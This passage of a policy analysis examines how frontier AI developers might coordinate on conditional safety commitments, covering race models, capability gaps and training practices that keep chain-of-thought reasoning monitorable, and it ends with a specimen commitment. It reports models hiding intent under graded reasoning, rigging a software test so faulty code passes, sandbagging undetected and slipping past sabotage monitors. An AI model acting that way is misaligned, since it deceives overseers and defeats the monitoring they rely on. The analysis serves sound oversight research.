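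The remaining countries used their bargaining power. Canada and Japan, worried about losing industry to countries without limits, made their ratification depend on generous credit for carbon absorbed by forests and land. According to Barrett, Russia took part because it had received more emission rights than it needed. Kyoto met its threshold and took effect in 2005, which made the targets legally binding. But Canada still did not have enough reason to meet its target, and its emissions that year were about 30% above it.

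In 1992 the European Community proposed a carbon and energy tax on condition that other rich countries did the same, and dropped it when they refused. Before Kyoto it offered to cut emissions by 15% if the others matched it, but they declined and Europe settled for 8%. These conditions protected Europe from paying alone, but did not give countries that preferred no deal a reason to join. Rivals could respond the same way to a frontier developer's conditional commitment, even if it was sincere.

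### Counting developers

Developers would first have to decide what to count. The number of companies is easy to check, but it treats small developers and leading ones alike. In November 2026, ten AI companies and the leaders of six countries backed the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety and security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic signed, along with smaller developers such as Cohere and Mistral, but that Google and Meta did not. A conditional commitment that required ten signatures could therefore have taken effect without Google. It would also need a rule against counting subsidiaries separately from their parent company. The Montreal Protocol has a similar rule, which does not count a regional organisation's ratification on top of those of its member states.

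Computing power is closer to consumption, the measure the Montreal Protocol used. Suppose five developers have 35%, 25%, 20%, 12% and 8% of the computing power used to train advanced models. The three smallest could meet a threshold of three companies with only 40% of the computing power. A threshold of two thirds of the computing power would prevent that, but it would give the largest developer a veto, since the other four have only 65%.

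Computing power is also hard to measure fairly. The parties would have to decide whether to count rented chips and chips that serve customers rather than train models. The Montreal Protocol could use figures from 1986 because consumption of the chemicals it controlled changed fairly slowly. Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, says total AI computing capacity has grown by more than 300% a year since 2022, so a baseline even two years old would leave out most of the chips in use.

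Distance from the best model, measured in months or in points on agreed tests, is the best guide to which outsiders could take a signatory's customers. But a comparison of released models would miss any that developers hold back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Using this distance to define frontier developers could also end signatories' duties at the worst time, because they might no longer qualify if an outsider pulled far ahead.

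These measures probably work best together. An independent body could list every developer whose models are within an agreed distance of the best one, counting unreleased models, and update the list every few months. The agreement might take effect once four of the five listed developers had signed, if they held at least two thirds of the listed developers' computing power. Signatories would then remain bound even if they fell behind.

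Requiring every developer on a longer list to join would be risky. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers on their policies for halting development when safety measures fall short. None scored above 50%, and eight scored 25% or less. Changing how models are trained is less demanding than halting development, but these scores give little reason to expect all twelve to sign.

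### Chinese developers, open-weight models and new entrants

Anthropic has said that a meaningful slowdown would need "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries". Goldstein thinks a global pause is impossible without Beijing, and names DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance among the Chinese developers. The argument for including them is strong for a pause, because any developer that keeps going gains on the others every month. But a training practice that reduces performance by a few percent could begin with American and European signatories if the Chinese developers were far enough behind.

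If Chinese developers were close behind, leaving them out would be harder to justify to customers and shareholders. But requiring their signatures would give them, and perhaps their government, a veto. One compromise, modeled on the Montreal Protocol's treatment of poorer countries, would let them start later and help with their costs but hold them to the same final standard as everyone else. Another would let the agreement begin without them and reopen it if a Chinese model came within a stated margin of the best one.

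Politics limits all of these. The employees' July petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, which suggests that its signatories don't expect companies to solve the problem alone. The US Treasury Secretary said in November that American and Chinese officials would discuss sharing ways to test advanced AI, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Shared tests could help establish who is at the frontier but would not commit any developer to a training practice.

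Countries outside the leading two have their own objection. In September 2026 the Los Angeles Times quoted Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, complaining that a few powerful labs in one country would agree on the standards and speed limits. Barrett raises a similar concern about climate treaties, where trade penalties would lack legitimacy if a few countries used them to enforce an unfair deal. Leading developers would invite the same complaint if they set the rules together and penalised everyone else for not following them.

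Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, make outsiders harder to identify. A developer may follow the practice in its own training and then release a model that others train further without following it. Those who adapt the model would not usually count as frontier developers, but their versions may be almost as capable as frontier models. The agreement could require signatories to keep the weights of their best models private, though some developers would then refuse to sign. If outsiders already offer a free model close to the frontier, the practice can make signatories' models only slightly less capable before customers switch.

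New companies could also reach the frontier after the agreement begins, so it should let them join on standard terms. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes one suitable arrangement, in which each developer signs its own contract with a shared outside auditor and agrees to pause certain work if one of its models fails the auditor's tests. A newcomer could sign the same contract without renegotiating the others.

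### Making it worthwhile to join

In the five-developer example, joining an agreement already in force leaves a developer 1.5 worse off. A benefit worth more than 1.5 that only signatories receive would therefore bring in all five. *The design of voluntary agreements in oligopolistic markets* (Brau and Carraro, 2011) studies a similar effect among competing firms that cut pollution. If outsiders get the full benefit, firms don't sign unless the agreement depends on meeting an industry-wide target. Requiring a minimum number of participants can lead every firm to sign when outsiders get only part of the benefit.

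If outsiders receive only 40% of the benefit in the five-developer example, D joins once A, B and C have signed, because it gets 1.5 by joining and 1.2 by staying out. E then joins too, because it gets 2.5 inside and 1.6 outside. The threshold protects the first three, and the others join because they gain more as members. Brau and Carraro also warn against letting members close the agreement to newcomers, because members may profit from keeping the group small.

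Outsiders also benefit from the lower risk, so developers need some other reason to join. Access to shared safety research would appeal mostly to smaller developers, since the leading ones have large safety teams. Withholding that research would also make outsiders' models more dangerous, which would harm the signatories. Signatories would therefore have good reason to share anything important with everyone, and outsiders would know this.

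Access to chips and cloud computing would be a much stronger incentive, because a frontier developer can't train without them. But a cloud company that turned away an outsider would lose a large customer, and some cloud companies develop competing models themselves. Suppliers would probably refuse outsiders only if a government required it. The chip maker Nvidia was among the six companies that signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments, in September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), but signing is a much smaller step than refusing to supply developers that don't sign.

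The penalty must also end when an outsider joins. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban worked as an incentive because a country could escape it by joining. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports a new US rule meant to stop companies based in China from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. If the rule applies to Chinese developers regardless of their safety practices, it gives them no reason to adopt any.

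Customers could have a similar influence. If governments, banks and hospitals bought models only from signatories, an outsider would lose part of its market wherever it was based, much as the Montreal Protocol's limits on consumption applied to imported chemicals. The rule should probably cover only models, not products made with their help. The protocol's negotiators planned to ban trade in products made using the restricted chemicals, but experts found that this was not feasible. Checking whether a supplier had used an outsider's model to write some of its software would be at least as hard.

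Governments could also reward signatories directly. Brau and Carraro cite Britain's climate agreements, which gave participating firms an 80% cut in a levy on energy. An AI regulator could similarly exempt signatories from part of a more burdensome rule, as long as the burden was heavy enough for outsiders to want the exemption.

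## Why leading and trailing developers value the same pledge differently

Some developers' models are more advanced than others', so a pledge with the same terms for everyone can be worth much more to one signatory than to another. Suppose a leader's best model can do 60 of the 100 tasks that customers care about, a follower's can do 54, and both improve by 2 tasks a month. The leader is three months ahead. The table shows where they would stand if both accepted a two-month delay, or if both adopted a practice that made every model 10% less capable.

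| | Leader | Follower | Difference | Leader's head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No practice | 60 | 54 | 6 | 3 months |
| Both lose two months | 56 | 50 | 6 | 3 months |
| Both lose 10% | 54 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 3 months |

The leader stays ahead under both practices. The 10% penalty slightly narrows the gap between the two products, but the follower still needs three months to reach the leader's current level, because each developer now improves by 1.8 tasks a month instead of 2.

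Adopting alone leaves a leader and a follower in different positions. A leader that adopts alone is still a month ahead with the delay and level with the follower with the 10% penalty. A follower that adopts alone falls five months behind with the delay and almost six with the penalty.

Other practices narrow the gap, at least for a while. Suppose a developer must pause for two months once its model can do 62 tasks. The leader reaches 62 in a month and pauses. By the end of the pause the follower can do 60 tasks, so the leader is only a month ahead. The follower reaches 62 a month later and pauses too, which restores the three-month gap. If the agreement lapsed before the follower had to pause, the follower would keep the two months it had gained.

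A safety practice can also rule out the follower's means of catching up. Suppose the follower thinks there is a 30% chance that an architecture that reasons without writing down its steps would let its model complete 10 more tasks, enough to pass the leader. If both developers promise not to use that architecture, the follower gives up its best chance of winning, while the leader can stay ahead without it.

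### Caution from in front and from behind

Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to a developer, coming second is worth 10, and a disaster leaves it with nothing. Cutting corners improves its chance of winning, but if it wins that way, there is a 20% chance of disaster. A leader might win 90% of the time if it is careful and 95% if it isn't, so its expected payoff is 91 with care and 76.5 without. A follower might win 10% of the time with care and 40% without, so cutting corners raises its expected payoff from 19 to 38. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that government officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they found lagging behind a rival unacceptable.

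In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-seeking firms that can each develop at any speed from a complete pause to a fixed maximum, while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more capable firm gets ahead of the safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In the cautious outcome, the leader goes a chosen distance beyond the safety research, then pauses until the research or its rival catches up. The follower always develops at full speed, because only the leader's capability determines the risk.

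If the risk is high enough, only the cautious outcome is stable, and the leader slows down even without a promise from the follower. If the risk is low, both firms race. At intermediate levels of risk, both outcomes are stable, and a pledge could help the firms settle on the cautious one. But this analysis assumes that a follower adds no danger, which is a poor assumption when the risk comes from AI models scheming, since a slightly weaker model can scheme too.

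A leader also has a position to lose. Anthropic's safety policy already makes some of the company's restraint depend on its lead. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company can do more to pull others towards responsible practices. He says his own company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, and concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. The blogger thezvi replies that a company can set an example from second place too. If so, keeping its influence over others is a weaker reason for a leader to refuse a pledge that might lose it first place.

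Many developers can't be sure whether they are leading or trailing, because rivals hold back models and rankings change quickly. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September. In the example above, a developer equally likely to be the leader or the follower would expect 55 from taking care and about 57 from cutting corners. A small reward for care, or a slightly higher risk of disaster, would lead it to choose care instead.

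### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this problem. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That team's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. The "enmity", e, is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, capability affects who wins more than skimping on safety does.

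Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between teams. But with n teams, it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, teams choose full safety. Otherwise, safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises.

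Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 2 and e at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. A model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, described in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), supports this by showing that dividing an industry among more firms shifts resources towards speed. Armstrong and colleagues found one exception: when skill matters enough and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams lowers the risk, because a weak team with reason to cut corners is less likely to win.

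Information about capability raises the danger because teams can use it to judge when cutting corners would benefit them. A team that knows it is weak reduces its safety to compensate. When everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, the level of enmity between teams. When e is 1, this is the most safety it can choose and still beat a rival that takes no precautions. A lead of 0.25 then means a 75% chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 or more means none. Ignorance is always safest in this model, but when enmity is low and skill matters little, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

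The model doesn't include a pledge, but adding one shows why a follower might care less about it. Suppose e is 0.5 and the leader is 0.25 ahead, with capabilities public. Without a pledge, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and gets 0.5, while the follower gets 0.25. If both promised full safety, the leader would still win and get 1, and the follower would get 0.5. With e at 1, the follower would get nothing either way, so it would have no reason to sign. The follower is also more tempted to cheat. Once the leader has committed to full safety, a follower with e at 0.5 could win by reducing its own safety to just under 0.75, and get almost 0.75 instead of 0.5.

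Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, hiding capabilities until release makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The conclusions differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose a safety level only once, so they can use information to gamble but not to respond to a rival's move. Frontier developers train new AI systems repeatedly, so their situation is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model. An agreement might still limit the danger by giving details of unreleased systems to an auditor but not to rivals.

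### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online research platform. 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338 people from 172 pairs. Each person played a company competing with one other. In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They could see each other's past choices and progress. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, and lasted 9.6 rounds on average.

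Each round paid both players 1 unit if both chose safe development and 2 units if both chose unsafe development. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 units and the safe player got 0.6. The main prize of 100 units, worth £2, went to whoever was further ahead at the end, or was split equally if they tied. Anyone who won or tied could then lose all their earnings from the race. Their risk was the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

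From the second round on, participants facing a maximum risk of 10% chose unsafe development 64% of the time, compared with about 56% in both the 60% and 90% groups. The researchers had predicted that people would be safer with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and that their attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would affect their behaviour. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were from South Africa, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two, so the groups aren't fully comparable.

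The clearest finding was that participants responded to their opponents' choices. If the opponent had just made an unsafe choice, the odds that a participant would do the same were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model.

The evidence that falling behind made people less safe is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. After rounds in which both players had been safe, each extra step behind was associated with about 34% higher odds of an unsafe choice in one model (p = 0.048) and 27% in another (p = 0.113), so only the first result was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Among participants who had just made an unsafe choice, those further ahead were estimated to be more likely to repeat it. In simpler models that did not separate these situations, being behind was not associated with higher odds. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, and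 they warn against reading them as cause and effect because a player's position depends on both players' earlier choices.

Fernández Domingos and Han then built an evolutionary model in which simulated players tend to copy strategies that earn more and occasionally switch at random. The four strategies were always safe, always unsafe, and two that started either safe or unsafe and then copied the opponent's last move. When earnings strongly influenced what players copied, "always unsafe" dominated at a maximum risk of 10%, "start unsafe, then copy" at 60%, and "start safe, then copy" at 90%. In the version that best fitted the participants, earnings barely affected which strategies spread. That version reproduced the higher rate of unsafe choices in the 10% group. But none of the four strategies depends on a player's position, so the model can't confirm that falling behind leads to risk-taking.

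The experiment is a weak guide to how companies would behave. Participants played as individuals against one rival, for a few pounds, and could not make binding promises. Only winners could suffer a setback, so when the maximum risk was 90%, deliberately staying half a step behind was sometimes better. An AI catastrophe would harm the losers too. The finding about opponents is more useful, because it fits many other experiments in which people cooperate as long as others do.

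### How large the gaps are

Gaps between the leading US developers are small. On Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, Anthropic had 1,503 points in March 2026, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481 (Stanford HAI, 2026). By the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53% of the time. Alibaba had 1,449 points and DeepSeek 1,424, so voters would prefer Anthropic's answers to theirs about 58% and 61% of the time, respectively.

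The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, its Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a practice that lowered a frontier developer's score by one point would set the developer back about 26 days. Among reasoning models, Google took the lead on this index from OpenAI at the end of March 2025 and lost it 16 days later.

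Chinese models are further behind. Epoch AI finds that they have trailed the US frontier on the same index by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap of four to 14 months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to that average, because Epoch uses release dates and US companies often hold back their best models for months.

The gap looks very different on other tests. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis based on LiveBench, a set of automatically scored tests, on which DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the best Chinese model at 47 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, a gap of 28%.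 Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, which slightly lowered the Chinese models' standing. The article estimates that the gap could grow to nine months as the US restricts access to chips and US companies make it harder for others to train models on the outputs of theirs (distillation).

Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, or 8 points on Epoch AI's index. This gap is slightly wider than in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Any conversion from points to months is rough, since 8 points would take almost seven months at 14 points a year. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, based on the Chinese model GLM-5.3.

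On these figures, a US leader that accepted a two-month delay alone could easily lose first place to another US company but would probably stay ahead of the Chinese developers. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* that what matters is how large the gap would be if US companies slowed down. The gap might shrink less than expected, because a pledge that delays US models also delays the Chinese developers who learn from them. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from US models, buy training data more cheaply after US companies had used it, or copy methods that US companies had proven.

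A leader may never feel far enough ahead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would make slowing down acceptable, and nobody had a clear answer. A pledge that applies only when its signatories feel secure might therefore never take effect, so it should state the required lead in months and name the test used to measure it.

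### Terms that both might accept

Staged duties require each developer to adopt the practice when its models reach a set level, as in the 62-task threshold example. The leader adopts it first, as in Fudenberg and Koh's cautious outcome, and the follower temporarily keeps its chance to close the gap. The leader needs assurance that the follower will adopt the practice too, so the agreement should bind the follower from the day it signs and last long enough for the follower to reach the threshold.

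Scaling the penalty to rank gives the follower a lasting gain on the leader. If the leader accepts a two-month delay and the follower only one, the leader's head start falls from three months to two. That could persuade a follower to sign, but the leader would agree only if the added safety were worth a month of its lead. Scaling by rank would also give developers a reason to hide their best models so that they ranked lower. And when models can fall six places in two months, a developer might face a different penalty by the time it finished training. Basing the penalty on fixed capability levels would avoid most of these problems, since a developer's duty would not change whenever a rival released a model.

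Side payments could let the leader keep its position and compensate the follower in money. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on Armstrong and colleagues' model to study a promise to share exceptionally large profits. A follower that receives part of the winner's profits minds losing less, which corresponds to a lower e. With two teams, μ at 2 and capabilities public, lowering e from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster from 42% to 23%. But money can't replace everything a follower hopes to win, so a government worried about military power, or founders who want to build the first powerful AI themselves, might refuse any sum.

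Sharing research works best when the follower finds the practice burdensome because it lacks the leader's methods. In the opening example, if the leader's help reduced the follower's penalty from 10% to 5%, the follower's model could do 51.3 tasks instead of 48.6, and the gap between the two would halve from 5.4 tasks to 2.7. The leader would lose part of its advantage, but it would face a safer rival and would not have to pay cash. The leader would be less willing to share methods that also made models more capable. If a follower's only hope of winning was a technique that the pledge bans, it would still need something else, such as a share of profits or a set date for reconsidering the ban.

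## Which training practices could be promised, and at what cost

Signatories to a pledge have to state what they will do differently when they train a model. The main candidates are not applying rewards to the chain of thought, avoiding architectures that reason in unreadable internal states, limiting long tasks graded only on their outcome, removing tasks that reward cheating, and training models explicitly against covert action. These practices differ a lot in how much they would burden a developer and how easily an outsider could check them.

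### Keeping rewards off the chain of thought

The case for this practice starts with an experiment by Baker and colleagues, in which an agent learned to hide its intent when its chain of thought was graded. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a later OpenAI paper, also applied direct reward pressure to the chain of thought, and its tests detected the resulting damage.

The rule has to cover more than graders that look for bad intentions. Korbak and colleagues point out that developers may also want to reward reasoning for being short, following a certain style or avoiding offensive content, and any of these rewards could make the reasoning a less faithful record of how the model reached its decision. The pressure can also be indirect. If human raters see the chain of thought, it may influence their ratings, and a grader trained on those ratings can pass on that influence without reading the reasoning.

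The best clue to how much frontier developers would lose by hiding the chain of thought from graders comes from an accident at OpenAI. Graders in some of its training could read the chain of thought by mistake, including in 1.5% of the attempts used to train GPT-5.4 Thinking. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI found that this access had no easily measured effect on the rewards. If graders give almost the same rewards either way, developers would lose very little by hiding the chain of thought from them. But these graders weren't designed to judge the reasoning. One that was might improve training more, so a developer that wanted such a grader would give up more by signing the commitment.

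To check this practice, an outsider would need to see the code that computes rewards and the text that graders receive, since examining a released model isn't enough. Even the developer may not know that it has broken its promise. Redwood Research notes that the error at Anthropic that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's chains of thought also affected two earlier models before anyone noticed. A smaller error of the same kind had already affected one of them, Opus 4.6. OpenAI found its own mistakes with a system it built to scan training runs automatically, and an assessor could ask every signatory to run something similar.

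### Avoiding unreadable reasoning

In a standard Transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models, information passes through the layers in one direction. A late result can get back to an early layer only if the model writes it down as text and reads it again. Any long sequence of reasoning steps therefore has to pass through the chain of thought. A looped Transformer removes this limit by feeding the output of a block of layers back into the same block several times before the model writes anything. The model can then do more of its reasoning in numbers that people can't read.

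OpenAI used this method, also called recurrent depth, in part of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, reports studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. On those figures, a developer that refused the method would need two to ten times as much computing power for the same performance. Unreadable reasoning is also harder for rivals to copy by training on a model's outputs, so a leading developer has a second commercial reason to adopt the method.

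An agreement might survive at one end of this range and not at the other. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, a post by a co-author of a policy paper on the subject, describes an informal survey of technical AI safety researchers. Their median guess was that unreadable reasoning would be ten times as efficient by the time of artificial general intelligence, though the answers varied hugely. The author suspects that coordination would fail if the advantage were more than about threefold. Both figures are guesses about a technology that had not yet beaten ordinary models when the post was written. The author also warns that a temporary agreement could backfire, because once it collapsed, developers might rush to apply all their computing power to the new architectures, causing a sudden jump in capability.

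A promise to avoid looping altogether might forbid too much. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues said the company had limited looping in Astra to keep the reasoning legible. Several experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra than about rivals taking the technique further. Signatories would need to agree on how much hidden reasoning to allow.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests that developers report a model's opaque serial depth as a multiple of the depth of some open-weight model. This measure, from Google DeepMind, is roughly how many steps of computation a model can perform in sequence without writing anything readable. Outside assessors could verify the figure without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false claims. That makes this practice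 easier to check than most, but the measure has gaps. For example, several copies of a model could share internal states while adding little to the measured depth.

### Limiting long tasks graded only on their outcome

A model that works on a task for hours or days may receive a reward only at the end, based on whether it succeeded. If it succeeded by deceiving someone or bypassing a restriction, and the grader didn't notice, training reinforces that behaviour too. Developers could limit how long such tasks run, cap their share of training, or reward good conduct during the task.

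Some evidence suggests that long tasks cause problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use, a model trained for long-running work failed in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests, improved the model's alignment on long tasks and began monitoring whole sequences of actions, then restored limited access. The company attributes the added risk to persistence, which gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. This doesn't establish that grading on outcomes caused the failures, or that shorter training tasks would have prevented them.

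The penalty could be very large, because customers want agents that can finish long jobs unattended. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of it. OpenAI's response suggests that developers would rather add safeguards to this kind of training than do less of it.

Rewarding the process instead of the outcome conflicts with the first practice, because a grader can't reward steps of reasoning without reading them. An older argument for rewarding each step, recalled in the online discussion of Korbak and colleagues' paper, is that it's safer because it teaches a model to follow a process that people endorse. A pledge that included both practices would have to limit these rewards to visible actions, such as commands run or files changed.

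Checking a limit on task length would require access to training records. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. An assessor with that kind of access could probably also check how long the tasks were and what the graders rewarded.

### Removing tasks that reward cheating

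Some training tasks reward a model for breaking the rules. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo) gives the example of a model that altered a software test so that faulty code would pass, after writing in its chain of thought that it would "fudge" the test. A model rewarded for this learns that it can succeed by ignoring what its developers want. The developer can prevent this by finding such tasks and fixing or dropping them.

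This takes staff time and some computing power for monitoring, and developers already have a commercial reason to do most of it. A conditional commitment might still help with the most thorough and expensive checks, if those checks would delay a release.

A developer that relies on the chain of thought to find faulty tasks will repair those on which models openly discuss cheating and miss those on which they cheat without mentioning it. Later models will train on the faulty tasks that remain. Korbak and colleagues warn that this could gradually select for reasoning that doesn't reveal cheating, even if no grader ever reads the reasoning. An outside assessor could look for the missed cases by trying to cheat on a random sample of tasks.

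### Training against covert action

The most direct approach is to train models not to act covertly, for example by giving them explicit rules against deceiving their developers and rewarding them for following the rules. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, studied anti-scheming training with OpenAI and found that the models also became more aware of being tested. A fall in covert behaviour during tests could therefore mean that a model has become more honest or that it has become better at recognising tests.

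OpenAI changed both the pre-training data and the grading for GPT-6 Astra to improve alignment. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding-agent tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra is also less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. If the monitors that raised the flags relied on the chain of thought, some of the drop in flags could reflect misbehaviour they missed.

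OpenAI doesn't report that this training reduced capability, and Astra was more capable than any model the company had previously deployed broadly. Poorly designed training could make a model interrupt its work to disclose trivial matters, but developers would have a commercial reason to fix that.

A bare promise to train against covert action would be nearly worthless, since a developer could keep it with a few examples. An assessor would have to judge whether the training as a whole encouraged honesty. Apollo has begun a pilot of this kind at OpenAI, with a team of six for four months. As the blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes it, Apollo will assess four claims:

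- OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will see relevant training data and records of changes made during training. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its published reports, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

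### Existing proposals for coordination

Few published proposals make any of these practices conditional on rivals. Delaney and colleagues come closest, treating the preservation of readable reasoning as a coordination problem. They suggest that companies could voluntarily agree to preserve it if the cost were low. If the cost were higher, governments might have to require companies to do so, through domestic rules or an international agreement. Their summary sketches ways to verify compliance but sets no participation threshold.

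After the reports about Astra's design, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. In the comments Kahn published, Kokotajlo asked mainly for "thoughtful technical specifications" and didn't say what would happen if some companies refused. The Frontier Model Forum's recommended norms don't depend on what rivals do either.

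### A specimen commitment

Not basing rewards on the chain of thought is the easiest of these practices to write into a conditional commitment, because the forbidden act is fairly well defined and adopting the practice would probably put a developer at only a modest disadvantage. The terms below are illustrative, and no developer has signed them.

| Term | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Scope | No reward may depend on what a chain of thought contains. The duty covers every general-purpose model, released or internal, that is at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. It applies to human raters, automated graders and the selection of chains of thought for further training. |
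| Exceptions | Monitors may read chains of thought to find misbehaviour and faulty tasks, but their findings may not become rewards. Developers may penalise length. They may grade chains of thought in experiments on models that do no real work and whose outputs train no other model. |
| Accidents | An accidental exposure is not a breach if the developer reports it within 14 days of discovery. If it affected more than 1% of training attempts, the developer must return to an unaffected version or let an outside assessor test the model before use. |
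| Participation threshold | Four of the five developers on an independent body's list must sign, and they must hold at least two thirds of the listed developers' computing power. |
| Start date | If enough developers sign by 31 March 2027, the duty begins for all of them on 1 June 2027, including in training already under way. |
| Evidence of compliance | Developers scan every training run for chains of thought in the text that graders receive. Every six months, an outside assessor inspects the reward code and a sample of that text, and interviews staff, who can also report problems in confidence. |
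| Review | After 12 months, signatories decide whether to keep, change or replace the practice, using results from shared monitorability tests. |

The capability standard and the six-month inspections follow Redwood's proposal on architecture. Including internal models matters because a developer may use them to produce training data for the models it releases.

Some of these terms are compromises. Korbak and colleagues warn that penalising length might lead a model to skip important reasoning, but forbidding the penalty would make models more expensive to run and the pledge harder to sign. Anthropic's 8% and OpenAI's 1.5% would both have exceeded the 1% limit, but nobody knows how much exposure is safe. Redwood points out that even a tiny share of frontier training may be more than the training in almost all the published experiments on this question.

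### Promises about methods and promises about results

The main objection to the specimen is that every signatory could comply and still end up with models nobody can monitor. Astra shows how this might happen. Its system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests undetected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the danger may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

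Models are also gaining control over what they write in their reasoning. To measure this, researchers ask a model to obey a rule as it reasons, such as working through a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that in March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking obeyed such rules only 0.3% of the time when its reasoning ran to 10,000 characters. The news site Forkast reports that the success rate rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra, though these figures may not be directly comparable with the March one.

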